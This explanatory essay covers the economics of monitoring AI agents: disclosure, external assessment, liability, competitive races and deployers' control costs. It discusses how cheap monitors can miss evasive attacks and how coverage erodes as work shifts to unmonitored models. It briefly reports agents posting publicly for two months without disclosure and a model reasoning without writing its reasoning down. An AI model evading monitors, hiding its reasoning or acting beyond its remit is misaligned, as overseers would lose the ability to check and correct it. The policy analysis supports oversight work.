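Customers can't see whether a company monitors its internal agents, and outsiders can miss even the consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had spent two months posting on a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose this. If two months of public posts could go unreported, a lack of monitoring could easily stay hidden for longer.

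Companies can make skipped oversight easier to spot by publishing how they monitor their agents. In October 2026, OpenAI described the layers of its internal monitoring, what the monitors had found and how it tests them. A rival that publishes nothing comparable would look worse to a careful customer. But even an honest account can be wrong. For example, OpenAI's estimate of the share of coding-agent traffic its monitor missed was far below what outside researchers' figures later implied.

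Voluntary reporting also depends on companies continuing to report when the news is bad. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes a public dispute over how much OpenAI's Astra model reasons without writing its reasoning down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report how much their models do this.

Outside assessors are harder to mislead than readers of a company blog. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such assessors could discover that a company isn't running a monitor it claims to have. But the company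 has to invite them, and companies with poor monitoring have the least reason to do so.

A legal duty would apply even to companies that would rather not be examined. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for such a rule. Kahn reports that Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. If every company had to monitor its agents, none could undercut the others by stopping.

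How well a duty to monitor works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose skipping monitoring saves a company 20 units of money, inspectors discover it with probability q, and the fine is F. Skipping is profitable on average if the expected fine, q · F, is less than 20. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 80 to make skipping unprofitable.

The duty also has to specify how much harm the monitor must catch. If it only requires companies to monitor all agents, a company could comply with a monitor that costs almost nothing and misses nearly every evasive attack. Inspectors could prevent this by planting harmful runs and counting how many the company detects.

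### A loss that falls mostly on others

Suppose monitoring costs a company 20 and lowers the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 0.5%. An incident would cost the company 500 and everyone together 5,000, including the company. The expected benefit is the 1.5-point reduction times the loss:

0.015 · 500 = 7.5 for the company

0.015 · 5,000 = 75 for society.

Monitoring would cost the company 20 and save it only 7.5, so it doesn't pay for the company. It is still worthwhile for society, which would save 75 for the same cost. Monitoring starts to pay for the company when its own loss reaches 20/0.015, or about 1,333, which is 27% of the total loss.

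Companies bear some of the losses from their incidents, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. An incident can also drive customers away or lead to lawsuits. For accidents that mainly affect paying customers, the company's share of the loss could easily exceed 27%. The share is likely to be much smaller for a theft from a third party or an attack on public infrastructure.

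The company's share matters even more when the company can choose between monitors. The next table adds a cheap monitor that costs 1 and lowers the chance of an incident to 1%.

| | Cost | Chance of incident | Net benefit to the company | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap monitor | 1 | 1% | 4 | 49 |
| Expensive monitor | 20 | 0.5% | −12.5 | 55 |

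The company buys the cheap monitor, although the expensive one would be slightly better for society. A company that bears only part of the loss may therefore monitor all its agents and still spend too little. In this example, cheaper monitors close most of the gap between what the company does and what would be best for society, because they cost less than the company is willing to pay. They wouldn't help with harms that only the expensive monitor can detect.

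### Two companies that both skip monitoring

The reasoning so far applies even to a company with no competitors. Now suppose that two companies compete, and each makes a profit of 100 before the costs of monitoring and incidents. If only one monitors, it loses business worth 10 to the other, which can charge less. Suppose also that an incident costs the responsible company 1,600 instead of 500. The table shows one company's expected profit.

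| | Other company monitors | Other company skips |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 72 | 62 |
| Skip | 78 | 68 |

When both monitor, for example, each makes 100 − 20 − 0.005 · 1,600 = 72. Each company earns 6 more by skipping, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip and make 68 each, less than the 72 they would make if both monitored. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable agreement to monitor would solve it.

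The companies' own loss L determines whether competition is really to blame. Each company skips if

0.015 · L < 20 + 10,

where 20 is the cost of monitoring and 10 is the business at stake. That gives three cases:

- If L is below 1,333, a company would skip monitoring even without a rival.
- If L is between 1,333 and 2,000, it would monitor if it had no rival but skips because of competition.
- If L is above 2,000, it monitors despite the competition.

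When each company bears only the original 500 of a loss, both skip oversight and make 90 each instead of 77.5, so neither wants an agreement to keep it. Outsiders bear the other 4,500 of each loss, so they need some way to change the companies' incentives.

Liability does this by raising L. If courts made the company pay 2,500 per incident, monitoring would earn 67.5 when the other company monitors and 57.5 when it doesn't, compared with 60 and 50 for skipping, so both companies would monitor. But a company can't pay more than it has. If an incident did 50,000 of damage and the company was worth 1,000, it would lose at most 1,000, which is still below 1,333, so it would skip monitoring. For very large harms, required insurance or a rule that applies before anything goes wrong should work better.

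Customers can have the same effect. Suppose they prefer monitored agents, and business worth 10 moves towards the company that monitors. At a loss of 1,600, a company then earns 72 or 82 if it monitors and 58 or 68 if it doesn't, depending on what the other company does. If the company's loss is only 500, the business that moves must be worth more than 12.5 for monitoring to be more profitable. Customers must also know which company monitors, which requires disclosure or outside assessment.

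### A race between several developers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyse a more extreme form of competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

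If a team wins safely, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s · e more than letting an equally safe rival win, so the expected gain is ε · s · e/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

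s = μ/(e · n),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It rises with μ, because when teams differ a lot in capability, cutting safety is less likely to change who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for μ = 2, where the range of possible capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

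| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if teams know their own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous in this model. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that knows nothing has to plan for the average case. The Next Web reports that Pachocki wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards AI that improves itself, and this result complicates the case for doing so. The model doesn't cover the publication of safety measures, which could reassure rivals that they needn't cut their own.

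Monitoring alone probably corresponds to a fairly large μ. If skipping it gains a company 26 days and the companies' positions are spread over six months, μ is about 7. For two companies with an enmity of 1, the formulas give a risk of 0% if neither knows any capabilities, 3% if each knows only its own, and 14% if each knows both. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the 26 days measure a lag in price rather than in research, and a company without monitoring still has other precautions.

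The model also assumes a single race with one winner, while real companies release new AI models all the time and can respond to each other's accidents. It is most useful as a complement to the example of the 5,000 loss, where companies skip monitoring because outsiders bear the harm. In the race, teams cut safety to win even though they would all lose everything in a disaster.

### Deployers who don't own the model

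Many companies that use agents rent the model from someone else. A bank that deploys one may answer to its regulator for what the agent does, yet have no access to the model's internal state and no control over when the vendor updates it. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, argues that such a company pays an additional cost:

realised control tax = instrumented-control cost + sovereignty discount cost.

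The instrumented-control cost is what monitoring would cost with full access. The sovereignty discount cost is what the deployer spends or gives up because it lacks that access. The deployer might pay for audit rights, build its own logging system, or forbid the agent to do tasks that the deployer can't monitor well enough. It usually can't use activation probes, which are among the cheapest monitors. Money can't replace some kinds of access, so the formula doesn't always give a finite number.

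Lim tested the idea in a simulation of an agent that handles disputed payments, using 1.35 million invented cases. Lim compared averages over many combinations of access, monitoring method and agent behaviour.

| Change in the deployer's position | Serious failures | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining a gateway that can hold actions before they happen | 5.5% to 3.1% | Successful interventions rise from 0.5% to 39.5% |
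| Going from no logs of inputs and outputs to complete logs | 6.2% to 3.4% | Failures it can explain afterwards rise from 0% to 78.6% |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4.5% to 0.6% | Completed tasks fall from 84.5% to 60.1% |

Restricting the agent's tools is the safest option in the table, but the agent completes about six fewer tasks for every serious failure avoided. People would have to do that work, and their wages wouldn't appear in a monitoring budget, so the deployer could report almost no overhead despite bearing a large cost.

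The simulation can't show how large these costs are in a real bank, because Lim wrote the agents' behaviour as simple rules and measured cost in arbitrary units. Some results also follow directly from the set-up; for example, a monitor that can't stop an action will have few successful interventions. A law that makes the deployer pay for incidents gives it a reason to monitor, but the vendor can monitor better and more cheaply. The deployer can demand logs and advance notice of updates in its contract, though it has little bargaining power if only one vendor sells a suitable model. Several deployers could also share the cost of an audit. If these options aren't practical, the vendor should be liable too.

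### What companies did in 2026

The Next Web reports that OpenAI added a 20% overhead in August 2026 and said it would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI was losing money at the time and doesn't expect a profit until at least 2030. This is a counterexample to the claim that competition makes such spending impossible.

OpenAI's decision is a poor test of price competition, however. The 20% reflected internal research, so the company had no particular customer to bill. The decision also came weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, when another incident would have been unusually embarrassing. And a company that can cover its losses with investors' money may behave differently when it needs a profit. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort was genuine, but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

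Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were solid and that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as those safeguards held. It cited a 186-page risk report. This judgement might be correct, or it might be convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Either way, it was about whether to delay development, not about monitoring. Anthropic was paying for monitoring too, including the tokens used by the monitor in Claude Code on several of its plans.

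Both companies announced these choices themselves, and a company that cut its monitoring would be unlikely to say so. These cases can therefore show that it is possible for a company to accept the cost of oversight, but not how common this is. To test whether competition erodes monitoring, researchers would need to track coverage, recall and overhead at several companies over time and see whether they fall after a rival cuts its prices or releases a better model.

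Even a costly safety measure can have a commercial benefit, which makes a company's motives hard to judge. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its model o1-preview from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good, because such training would have made it less useful for monitoring. His secondary reason was that hiding it made the model harder for competitors to copy. A company under more competitive pressure might therefore have made the same choice.

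OpenAI's data on computing power show another way competition for resources can weaken a safety measure. On August 7, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

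The 59.2% figure therefore overstates what OpenAI lost to the restriction, because the chips stayed in use. But the restriction also moved work to models it didn't cover. Expensive monitoring could have the same effect if it covers only the strongest models. A team that has to fit monitoring into its computing budget could switch to a slightly weaker model that doesn't require it, and the company's monitoring coverage would fall without anyone deciding to cut it.
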